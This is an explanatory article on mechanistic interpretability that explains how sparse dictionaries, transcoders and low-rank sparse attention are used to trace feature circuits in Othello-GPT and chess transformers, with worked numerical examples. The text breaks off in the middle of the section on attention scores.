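# Tracing circuits of dictionary features in Othello and chess transformers

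## What Othello and chess models must compute, and what a feature circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's output by its internal parts and how they interact. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, are hard to interpret directly. Researchers can make them easier to interpret with a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring components called dictionary features. Many of these features match something a person can name. Researchers then trace circuits by working out which earlier features produced a later feature or the network's final answer.

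Board games are convenient for testing this kind of tracing because their rules determine exactly which moves are legal. Researchers can check a proposed explanation of a predicted move against those rules. This check is limited, though, because the rules don't determine how a network arrives at a legal move.

### The rules of Othello as a logical condition

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc so that a straight row of the opponent's discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls this outflanking. The player then turns over all the discs in every outflanked row. A player who cannot outflank any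 discs must pass, but passing is otherwise not allowed. The player with more discs at the end wins, though winning doesn't matter for the Othello models that researchers have studied most.

Legality is a Boolean condition on the board. For the player about to move, let E(q) be true when square q is empty, M(q) when it holds one of the player's own discs ("mine"), and T(q) when it holds one of the opponent's ("theirs"). Write q + kd for the square k steps from q in direction d, and count anything off the board as false. Then:

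Legal(q) = E(q) AND, for some direction d and some n from 1 to 6, [ T(q + d) AND … AND T(q + nd) AND M(q + (n + 1)d) ]

A legal move in Othello must be on an empty square, and in at least one of eight directions from that square, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs must end at one of the player's own. Across all 64 squares, there are 1,036 possible patterns of this kind, each with a different combination of starting square, direction and length.

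In the federation's sample game, Black opens at C4 (letters for columns, numbers for rows), which traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White replies at C3. The diagonal C3, D4, E5 now has white at both ends, so D4 turns white again. In the table, ● is a black disc, ○ a white one, and × a square where Black may now play.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | | × | | | |
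| **3** | | ○ | × | | |
| **4** | | ● | ○ | ● | |
| **5** | | | ● | ○ | × |
| **6** | | | | × | |

D3 is legal because D4 below it is white and D5 beyond that is black. A program that missed the second flip would still have D4 as black, so it would reject D3 and accept B2 and F6, which are illegal. The move list "C4, C3" doesn't include D4, even though all three verdicts depend on the color of the disc there.

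Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sort illegal Othello moves into three classes: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that flank nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The third class is formally a special case of the second, because such a move flanks nothing for the player whose turn it is. It deserves its own name because a network can get every disc right and still lose track of whose turn it is. The number of moves played usually determines the turn, but a forced pass lets one player move twice in a row.

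### Othello-GPT and the board it never receives

The model at the centre of this literature comes from Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers, a width of 512 (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each move) and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre four. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves, and its only task was to predict the next move from the moves so far. The input contains no board, no colours and no rules. Even the fact that C4 lies next to B4 is something the network has to pick up from the games. (Li and colleagues list the opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which is the federation's starting position mirrored top to bottom. Square names do not always carry over from one paper to the next.)

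After training, the model's first choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot account for this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game opening at C5, a quarter of the game tree, and it still erred only 0.02% of the time. A version trained on about 112,000 human championship games did worse, at 5.17%. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the model puts on illegal moves, and found that it rose over the game to 7.1% at the 58th move. The two results are compatible, because the model's first choice can be legal even when it puts some probability on illegal moves, but a full account of the model would have to cover that probability too.

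In random training games, every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves and gives none to illegal ones. The training target therefore depends only on which moves are legal, not on strategy. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports log-probabilities near −2 for legal moves and near −11 for illegal ones in the games he examined, or probabilities of roughly 1 in 7 and 1 in 60,000.

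Applying the condition requires the current colour of every disc, which depends on all the flips so far. A conventional program would keep a board in memory and update it after each move. A transformer has no such loop, because it has a fixed number of layers and its early layers at one move cannot read the board it finished computing at the previous move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that updating move by move would take one layer per move, up to 60, and the model has eight. The model must instead rebuild the position at every point of the game in parallel, and it seems to do this mostly with many local rules that work side by side.

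Chess networks of the kind that engines use face nearly the opposite problem. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network that receives the board directly as 64 tokens, one per square, and so doesn't have to reconstruct it. The network must produce a good move and, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a prediction of the game's result. It plays at grandmaster strength without searching ahead. The rules of chess still let a researcher check whether a feature for "squares my bishop can reach" is active on the right squares. But they give no formula for a good move comparable to the condition above, so a proposed circuit for a sacrifice is much harder to verify than one for a legal Othello move.

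### The parts of a transformer

Othello-GPT turns each move into a list of 512 numbers, and this list is the start of that move's residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, with x for the stream at one move:

x(after attention) = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x(next layer) = x(after attention) + MLP(x(after attention))

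Components only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything added so far. Tracing is possible because any linear function of the stream splits exactly into one share per component.

Attention layers carry information from one move to another. Each layer has several heads (eight in Othello-GPT), and each head selects earlier moves and, separately, determines what to copy from them. In the game above, a head might copy "C4 has been played" into the stream at the later move C3. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that draw only on the moves of the player about to move and others that draw only on the opponent's.

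A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer handles each move's stream separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result back down to width 512. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. The nonlinear step matters because a weighted sum alone cannot compute a logical AND, and the legality condition contains many ANDs. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 appears, based on its input weights, to detect that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine (Nanda counts columns from zero). Those squares lie on a diagonal, so the neuron seems to implement one of the 1,036 bracketed patterns, together with the test that the starting square is empty.

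A final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, per square, and a softmax converts these logits into probabilities. If D3 scores much higher than B2 after the moves C4 and C3, the model has in effect got the second flip of D4 right.

### Mine, theirs and empty

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as "D4 is white", from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so a successful one identifies a direction in activation space, called the probe direction. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more confident the prediction.

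Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, while a probe with a nonlinear layer got down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda's later study of individual neurons suggested otherwise. Some neurons were active on every other move, and neuron 1393 seemed to detect white on D1 with black on E2 at odd moves and the reverse at even moves. The network plays both sides in turn and labels discs relative to the player whose turn it is.

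Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board accurately once they changed the labels to mine, theirs and empty. Its accuracy reached up to 99.6%, against 75.0% for a linear probe with the old labels and 61.8% for guessing each square's usual state at that point in the game. The linear probe did worse with the old labels because the direction that stands for a black disc when Black is to move stands for a white disc one move later.

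An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. No later layer might use it, or a powerful probe might be doing the computation itself. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and checking how the predicted moves change. Nanda and colleagues added a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer, for instance to change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With the edit, the average was 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 that Nanda and colleagues report for Li and colleagues' much more complex method. Edits that erased a disc brought the average to 0.02. The same team also found a direction for discs flipped by the latest move, which nobody had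 trained the model to track.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, have since confirmed both the 99% accuracy and the near-zero errors after editing. They could also rebuild the 192 separate directions (64 squares with three labels each) from one set of parts for the squares and another for their contents, using 57.5% as many parameters. So a direction that can be used to read a square and steer the moves correctly may still be a projection of something with more structure.

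The board does not account for everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found positions where the right legal moves emerged at an earlier layer than the full, correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model then uses simpler shortcuts alongside the board computation. Edits to the board still worked in endgames, with 0.112 errors. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Vafa and others in which the championship version of the model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position.

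### Superposition and dictionary features

Dictionaries are needed because many neurons are harder to interpret than neuron 1393 appears to be. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and one likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, an Othello model that gave each of the 1,036 line patterns its own direction in a stream of width 512 could not keep all the directions at right angles, so reading one pattern would pick up traces of others. The overlap would be tolerable because only a few of the patterns occur on any one board.

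The definition of superposition has become stricter over time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can read each feature back to within a stated error. The type of decoder matters because two rarely active features can share one dimension and remain almost perfectly readable to a decoder with a simple nonlinearity, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. The definition requires overlap because a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the feature directions are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with individual neurons.

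A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling such features apart. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and the activation strengths f are zero or positive. The encoder computes the strengths from x with one matrix and one nonlinear step. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Nobody supplies labels. A person looks afterwards at the inputs where a feature is active and tries to describe it. (Related designs, transcoders and Lorsa, imitate what a whole layer does to its input.)

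In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of this kind on their own Othello model, which has six layers, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters. It differs in size from the original Othello-GPT, although the two often go by the same name. One feature in its first MLP layer is active when the current move is at c-1 and flips the disc to the right. Other features, in the middle layers, track the state of single squares, much as the probes do, although He and colleagues trained the dictionaries without labels for the squares.

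How much we can conclude from a readable feature is debatable. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

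### Circuits, and two ways to find them

A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together compute some behaviour. If C0 is a legal move because of the discs on D1 and E2, the circuit for its legality would include the units that represent C0 as empty, D1 as theirs and E2 as mine, a unit that combines the three, and that unit's effect on the score for C0. The units can be neurons, probe directions or dictionary features, and a circuit made of dictionary features is a feature circuit. Nanda argues for splitting such a circuit into two parts that can be studied separately, one that computes the board state from the moves and one that computes the scores from the board state.

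The established way to find circuits is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal activation, reruns the model and measures what changes. For example, one could feed in the moves C4 and C3, replace the activation at some layer with one from a game where D4 is black, and see whether the score for D3 falls. Ablation is a form of patching that removes a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. He et al. object that patched activations may be unlike any the network produces on its own, that other components can compensate for the patch, and that the number of patches grows with the square of the number of units. Nanda had already seen such compensation in Othello-GPT. The final MLP layer normally seemed to lower a particular move's score, but it lowered the score less when he patched something earlier in the network.

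He and colleagues propose patch-free tracing instead, which calculates each upstream feature's contribution, meaning its share of a downstream feature's activation or of a move's score. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, and a dictionary turns each output into a sum of features, so one ordinary run provides most of what is needed to calculate these contributions. They describe only that run, and deleting a feature would not necessarily change the score by its share.

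Dictionary features may not be the best units for a circuit, which could also be built from neurons or probe directions. The outputs of all the neurons in an MLP layer, plus a constant, add up to exactly the layer's output. But a circuit that keeps only a few neurons omits what the others contribute, and those it keeps may be polysemantic. Probe directions are readable by construction, but they cover only the properties somebody thought to label. Dictionary features need no labels, but they leave a reconstruction error that belongs to no feature. Because the correct answer is known for every square of every Othello position, researchers can fairly test whether dictionary features yield circuits that are easier to read and leave out less of the computation than circuits of neurons or probe directions.

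## Where the dictionaries are placed

Researchers can train a dictionary on any activation in a transformer, but the site they choose determines whether they can link its features to those of other dictionaries. Suppose a layer-1 feature stands for "d-2 is mine" and a layer-2 feature is active on boards where d-2 is mine. To calculate how much of the second feature's activation comes from the first, researchers have to know what the first feature adds to the residual stream and how strongly the second responds to it. The rest of the activation comes from other additions to the stream, so researchers have to describe those too.

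He and colleagues compared five sites: the word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a move when it enters the network), the output of an attention layer, the hidden layer of an MLP (where the neurons are), the output of an MLP, and the residual stream. They chose the embedding and the two kinds of output because these are where the model writes to the stream.

### The stream as a sum of features

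The residual stream is a running sum, so if the embedding and every layer's output have their own dictionaries, a researcher can replace each term by its features. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a follow-up from the same group on the language model GPT-2, write the result as

x = p + Σ_S ( Σ_i f_i^S d_i^S + ε^S )

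Here S runs over all the dictionaries upstream of that point, f and d are the activation strengths and directions of their features, and p is a vector marking the token's position in the sequence. ε^S is the reconstruction error, the difference between a component's output and its dictionary's reconstruction of it.

Each feature contributes f_i^S (w · d_i^S) to any weighted sum of the stream with weights w. The score for a move and the information that an attention head copies are both weighted sums of this kind. LayerNorm complicates this because it divides the stream by its standard deviation before each layer, and the standard deviation depends on every feature at once. He and colleagues therefore hold it at the value it had in the run they are explaining. This leaves the result of that run unchanged, but the contributions then exclude any effect a feature has on the standard deviation.

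Including ε makes the equation exact, but nobody can trace the error further back. An error that is small overall can still matter if it lies along w. Ge and colleagues remove the errors before isolating a circuit, though they note that the errors tend to help the model's performance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the errors in the graph as nodes with outgoing links and no incoming ones. This seems better, since it shows how much of a prediction remains unexplained. With error nodes in the graph, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) can compare dictionaries by a replacement score, the fraction of the influence from input to output that never passes through an error node.

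### The objections to the other two sites

Decomposing the residual stream directly seems simpler because a single dictionary covers everything the network has computed up to some depth, but He et al. see a problem both with sharing one dictionary across depths and with training a separate one for each. A shared dictionary has to represent activations whose distribution changes from layer to layer. Separate dictionaries avoid this, but each has its own set of directions. "d-2 is mine" might be feature 40 after layer 2 and feature 731, in a slightly different direction, after layer 3. Subtracting one description from the other does not reveal what layer 3 wrote, because part of the difference comes from the change of dictionary, so the corresponding features have to be matched first.

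The residual stream is still a reasonable site for finding which features matter at one depth, though this does not explain how earlier features produced them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an experiment in which an 18-layer language model, with one dictionary halfway up, had to name Michael Jordan's sport. The researchers used gradients to score each feature by its effect on the answer, and the top feature responded to basketball words.

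The objection to the MLP hidden layer is partly that it needs a larger dictionary. If the number of features grows in proportion to the activation's width, the number of weights in the dictionary grows with the square of the width. He and colleagues put the increase at 4 to 16 times. Their Othello model falls at the upper end, with 512 neurons per MLP layer and a residual stream of width 128. With eight features per dimension, a dictionary for the neurons would have about 4.2 million weights, more than three times as many as the whole model, while a dictionary for the layer's output would have 0.26 million.

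The hidden layer can also yield features that have no effect. The output matrix turns 512 numbers into 128, so it maps at least 384 independent directions in the hidden layer to zero. A feature along one of these could be active and easy to interpret without changing anything downstream. Despite both objections, dictionaries can be trained on the hidden layer, as Bricken and colleagues had done. The output matrix is linear, so a researcher can multiply a hidden-layer feature by it to see what the feature adds to the stream. But for tracing, using the output takes less compute, and the output contains only what later layers can use.

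### The Othello dictionaries

He et al. trained their six-layer model on about a billion sequences. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it encourages redundancy and so makes circuits harder to read. They also used two fewer layers than the original Othello-GPT to avoid repeating its analysis. Their model's accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

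Each dictionary is a plain sparse autoencoder with 128 inputs, 1,024 features, and separate encoder and decoder weights. Because activations grow larger in later layers, He and colleagues used smaller sparsity penalties there. They concede that the penalties may have been too small overall. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but about 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead (never active in 50,000 inputs), leaving roughly 250 working features.

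These features are not very sparse. Anthropic reported an average of about 60 to 100 active features per dictionary, approaching 128, the width of the stream, in the late MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries typically had 10 to 20 active features for a layer of width 512. The near-perfect reconstruction is less impressive than it sounds, because any 128 independent directions can reconstruct any 128 numbers exactly if their strengths may be negative. Across all the dictionaries, about 1,000 features are active in each residual stream, so the sum in the equation above has far more terms than the stream has dimensions.

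He and colleagues attribute the density mostly to the game, since many facts are true of a full board at once and the number of active features rises as the game goes on. They also suspect that the way they trained the dictionaries contributes. Anthropic's researchers commented that dictionaries like these tend to be polysemantic at lower activations, and that sparser ones might give clearer circuits that better predict the effects of ablation. Both explanations could be right, and we can't distinguish their effects using a single set of dictionaries.

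### What the features stand for, layer by layer

To label a feature, He and colleagues took the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. Individual boards were hard to read and made it easy to see false patterns, so they plotted statistics over the whole set, such as who was to move, where the latest move was, which squares were legal and which discs had flipped. For feature 622 of the first attention layer, the latest move was at f-1 in all 2,048 positions, so they labelled it "current move is f-1". The method works well for strong activations but reveals little about weak ones, where Anthropic's researchers expected problems.

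The name L5M733 refers to feature 733 in the dictionary for the MLP output of layer 5. Names of attention features have A in place of M. Layer numbers start at 0, and the letter in a square's name gives the row.

| Where | What the features describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0A and L0M, also L1M to L3M | Position of the current move, sometimes with the disc it flips | L0A53: move at g-3; L0M996: move at a-4, flipping the disc above |
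| L1A to L4M | State of a square | L1A626: f-1 is theirs; L1M158: e-2 is mine |
| L5A | Empty squares | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| L5M | Legal moves | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

The features appear in roughly the order a person might use to apply the rules: take the latest move, work out the discs, check which squares are empty, and then decide what is legal. The legality features appear in an MLP layer, which makes sense because legality requires several conditions to hold at once, and each feature adds directly to the score of its square. He et al. report that the dictionaries found every type of feature that earlier probing had found, but this does not mean they found every feature.

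A catalogue like this lists what each layer outputs. The order suggests that the "mine" and "theirs" features feed the legality features, but establishing this requires tracing.

### Transcoders

Tracing is hardest at the MLP layers. Let x be the input to an MLP layer and y = MLP(x) its output. A sparse autoencoder on the output computes

f = ReLU(W_E y + b_E), ŷ = W_D f + b_D

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and ŷ is the rebuilt output. The upstream features are inside x, and the autoencoder receives only y. Between the two are 512 neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. The features can show that the layer wrote "c-3 is mine" without giving any indication of what in the input caused it.

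*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later feature on one input, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish one is active. Gradients have the same limitation, because the gradient through the neurons changes with the input.

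Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues at about the same time, developed the transcoder to get round this. Its architecture is almost that of the autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input and has to predict the layer's output:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D f + b_D

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The second term is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting its weight. Since the encoder now works on the stream itself, the contribution of an upstream feature i to a transcoder feature j at the same token is simply

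f_i (e_j · d_i)

where e_j is row j of the encoder matrix. The first factor depends on the input. The second is a constant that a researcher can compute from the weights.

A transcoder has a nonlinear step, as the MLP does, but Ge and colleagues argue that the transcoder's is acceptable because its hidden units are sparse and interpretable. Each nonlinear step in the transcoder belongs to a feature, whereas those in the MLP belong to neurons that lie between the features. The input to each transcoder step is a weighted sum, once LayerNorm is held fixed. Suppose a feature for "c-3 has just flipped" has three upstream features that each contribute 1, and a constant of −2.5. When all three are active, the sum is 0.5 and the feature is on. If one is inactive, the sum is −0.5 and the feature is off. The weights and the constant therefore show that the feature is an AND of the three upstream features.

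An autoencoder describes a layer's output, and a transcoder also offers an account of how the layer computed it. That account may be wrong, because training rewards a transcoder for matching the layer's output, which it could do through a different computation. With an autoencoder, the original neurons still do the computing. Ameisen and colleagues note that their replacement model, which uses transcoder features in place of neurons, may also compute differently from the original model, and they test its circuits by perturbing features in that original model.

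The error also has a different meaning for a transcoder. It is ε = MLP(x) − ŷ, which includes any part of the layer's computation that the transcoder failed to imitate. Adding it back restores the original output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this works only for the input on which it was measured. Without this correction, errors can build up from layer to layer. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model matched the original's most likely next token in only about half of their test cases, which excluded easy ones.

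Transcoder features seem to be no less interpretable than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. On three language models, transcoders also matched or beat autoencoders in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The comparison may have slightly favoured transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on them.

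Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_D^{k→ℓ} f^k

This shortens circuits in which several layers would otherwise repeat the same feature. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one for the chess model Maia-3, but only for two middle layers, partly because of limited computing power. For tracing, covering only two layers brings back the original placement problem, because what all the other layers write remains unnamed.

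### Lorsa

Once an attention head's pattern is fixed, its output is a linear function of the residual stream, so a dictionary on the attention output is enough to split a feature's activation among upstream features. But several heads may produce one feature together, and each may also have other functions. An explanation of why the model attended to a particular move then has to account for several attention patterns, none of which is specific to that feature.

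Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer's few heads with thousands of small units, of which only a few are active at each token. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, define unit h by

v_j^h = w_V^h · x_j

z_i^h = Σ_j A_ij^h v_j^h

output at token i = Σ_h z_i^h w_O^h, over the K units with the largest z_i^h

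A_ij^h is the attention from token i to token j, calculated from queries and keys as in an ordinary head. The value v_j^h is a single number, whereas an ordinary head copies a vector. The unit multiplies this number by the attention, sums the results over tokens, and writes the total along one direction, w_O^h. Its activation z is therefore a sum of one term per source token j, and each term is itself a sum of A_ij^h f_k (w_V^h · d_k) over the features k active at that token. This decomposition is linear when the attention pattern is held fixed, but the softmax that produces the pattern is still nonlinear.

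The units are not fully independent, because groups of them share queries and keys. He, Wang and colleagues chose this design after finding that accuracy fell sharply when they shrank the queries and keys instead of keeping them at full size. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 units per layer share 96 sets of query and key weights, while the original layer has 12 heads. About half of the units correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter to two, and the rest to three or more, which is good evidence that some functions are spread across several heads.

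A Lorsa is trained only to match the attention layer's output, so its attention patterns may differ from the model's. In one comparison, Lorsas that had to keep the original query and key weights left 12.4% of the output's variance unexplained, against 11.3% for those that learned their own from scratch. A researcher who wants to know which positions the original model attended to has to check the learned patterns against the model's. A Lorsa usually has a larger error than an autoencoder on the same layer, as expected, since the autoencoder receives the activation it has to reconstruct. The two errors tend to be large on the same tokens, so some of the error may come from a limitation of sparse dictionaries in general.

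With a transcoder for each MLP layer and a Lorsa for each attention layer, every write to the residual stream after the embedding is broken into named features, with a proposed account of how they arose. Lin and colleagues use this combination throughout their chess network. Their transcoders keep only the K largest activations and set the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features directly. The combination has since been used on language models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that lead a Lorsa unit to attend from one token to another.

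## Tracing features through attention layers

An attention head's OV circuit, formed by its output and value matrices, determines what it copies from earlier tokens. Its QK circuit, formed by its query and key matrices, determines which tokens it copies from. He et al. trace the OV circuit first, taking the tokens the head attended to as given and working out which upstream features supplied the copied information. They then trace the QK circuit to find out why the head attended to those tokens.

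### What a head copies

Suppose we want to explain feature Y, from the dictionary for an attention layer's output, at token i. Head h gives each token j, up to and including i, an attention weight A_ij^h, and these weights add up to 1. The head multiplies the input x_j at each token by W_V, which shrinks it to the head's own width, and by W_O, which brings it back to the width of the stream. The layer then sums the results over tokens and heads:

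Out_i = Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h W_O^h W_V^h x_j

The input x_j is the residual stream at token j after LayerNorm. Most of LayerNorm is linear and can be folded into W_V, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation σ_j. The stream itself is a sum of upstream features, so

x_j = (1/σ_j) ( Σ_k f_kj d_k + r_j )

where f_kj is the activation of upstream feature k at token j, d_k is its direction, and r_j collects the position vector, the constants and the reconstruction errors.

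The dictionary calculates Y's activation by taking the dot product of the layer's output with Y's encoder row e_Y, adding a constant b_Y and setting negative results to zero. Putting the three steps together gives, before that last operation,

activation of Y = Σ_h Σ_j Σ_k A_ij^h (f_kj / σ_j) (e_Y · W_O^h W_V^h d_k) + (the same sum for r_j) + b_Y

Each term of the triple sum corresponds to one head, one token and one upstream feature. The term is the product of the attention weight, the feature's rescaled activation and a number that depends only on the weights of the model and dictionaries. That number measures how strongly Y responds to the head's copy of the feature. Summing a feature's terms at one token over all heads gives the feature's contribution to Y from that token.

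In the full network, Y's activation is not linear in the upstream activations, because A and σ change with them. If we fix A and σ at their values from the run, each term contains exactly one upstream activation, so doubling that activation doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged. The terms still add up to Y's actual activation in that run. But the QK circuit reads the same stream as the OV circuit, so a feature can also affect Y by changing where the head attends, and the sum omits this effect.

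### A worked example

He and colleagues call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player who made the move at that token. In the earlier legality condition, "mine" referred to the player about to move. White makes moves 6 and 8 and Black makes move 7, so a white disc on d-2 is "mine" at moves 6 and 8 and "theirs" at move 7.

In an invented model with a stream of width 2, "d-2 is mine" has the direction (1, 0) and "d-2 is theirs" has the direction (0, 1). The "mine" feature has activation 2 at move 6, and the "theirs" feature has activation 1.5 at move 7. We want to explain a downstream feature for "d-2 is mine" at move 8, which has encoder row (1, −1) and constant −0.2. Every σ is 1.

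This model has two heads. The own-move head attends to move 6 with a weight of 0.6 and copies its input unchanged. The opponent head attends to move 7 with a weight of 0.8 and move 6 with a weight of 0.1, and its matrices swap the two coordinates, turning "theirs" into "mine" and "mine" into "theirs". The rest of the attention goes to tokens that contain no information about d-2.

| Source | Own-move head | Opponent head | Total |
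|---|---|---|---|
| "d-2 is mine" at move 6 | 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 1.0 |
| "d-2 is theirs" at move 7 | 0 | 0.8 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 |
| **Activation** | | | **2.0** |

The swap is useful because the opponent head reads mostly from the opponent's moves, where every label is reversed for the current player. The head also puts a small weight on move 6, where the swap makes a correct label wrong. As a result, the own-move head contributes 1.2 to the move-6 feature's total of 1.0, a share of 120%. The share exceeds 100% because the other terms add up to −0.2.

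If the move-6 feature's activation were 3 instead of 2, the downstream activation calculated from the table would be 2.5. In a real model, the value might differ because the change could also alter the attention weights and σ.

### The discs around d-3 at move 8

He et al. gave their six-layer Othello model a randomly chosen game and decomposed the most active feature in the attention output of layer 2 at move 8. This feature, L2A474, describes six squares around d-3. White has just played at b-4 and flipped the disc on c-3. The three largest contributors come from the MLP output of layer 1, each at a different move, and together they cover the six squares.

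| Contributor | Read from | What it describes there | Label at move 8 | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 | Move 6 (White) | d-2 is mine | Mine | 5 |
| L1M755 | Move 7 (Black) | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | Theirs | 2 |
| L1M379 | Move 8 (White) | c-3 and d-4 are mine | Mine | 5 |

The discs on c-2, d-3 and e-4 stay black from move 7 to move 8. Only their label changes, because Black made move 7 and White made move 8. L1M755 represents them as "mine", yet it adds to the activation of a feature that represents them as "theirs", so the relabelling must take place in the weights that connect the two. Head 2 carries this contribution. Head 5 carries the other two, which come from White's own moves and need no relabelling. (By move 8 the MLP in layer 1 has already registered that c-3 flipped, so head 5 only has to copy this within the same token.)

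He and colleagues speculate, based on the attention patterns, that head 5 attends to the current player's moves and head 2 to the opponent's. This would explain how fixed matrices can do the relabelling. A head that reads only from the opponent's moves can exchange "mine" and "theirs" in everything it copies, which would not work if it also read from the current player's moves.

For each of the three contributors, He and colleagues also divided the total passing through the layer's OV circuits among the heads. The leading head supplied 110%, 105% and 113% of these totals, so the remaining heads together contributed −10%, −5% and −13%. The paper describes their individual contributions as near zero. Each path therefore relies almost entirely on one head. Several heads can also perform a function together, which researchers call attention superposition. For example, the same decomposition showed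 heads 6 and 7 of layer 0 jointly activating another feature, L0A629.

These percentages are shares of one contributor's path and don't measure how much of L2A474's activation the contributor explains. Shares of a feature's whole activation can also exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues studied a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets, using text like "[1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of the activation at a "1", 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". By the "3", the inner bracket has closed and a feature for closing brackets suppresses the activation, so the total after negative terms is only about a third of the opening-bracket feature's contribution.

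The top three contributors to L2A474 account for only a small part of its activation. He et al. report that most of the others have the same or nearly the same meaning, and they attribute this to redundancy in the model, which persisted even though they trained it without dropout. If they are right, the account of where the information comes from could be mostly correct although the three named features supply little of it. But they don't report how many of the other contributors fit this description or how much they add. They also stress that their circuits describe particular inputs and don't explain the model in general.

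A list of the largest positive contributors can also omit conflicting contributions. At move 7, c-3 was still black, so the move 7 token holds an outdated state for that square. He and colleagues suspect that heads inevitably retrieve some outdated states, and that more recent information, such as the features for newly flipped discs, usually compensates for them. They conjecture that some of the model's wrong predictions occur when this compensation fails. Testing this would require tracing the negative contributions as well, in games where the model picks an illegal move, which they leave for future work.

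### Why a head attends to a token

The attention weights held fixed so far come from scores. For one head, the score from token i to token j is

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √w

where w is the width of the head's query and key vectors. Token i supplies the query and token j the key. The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

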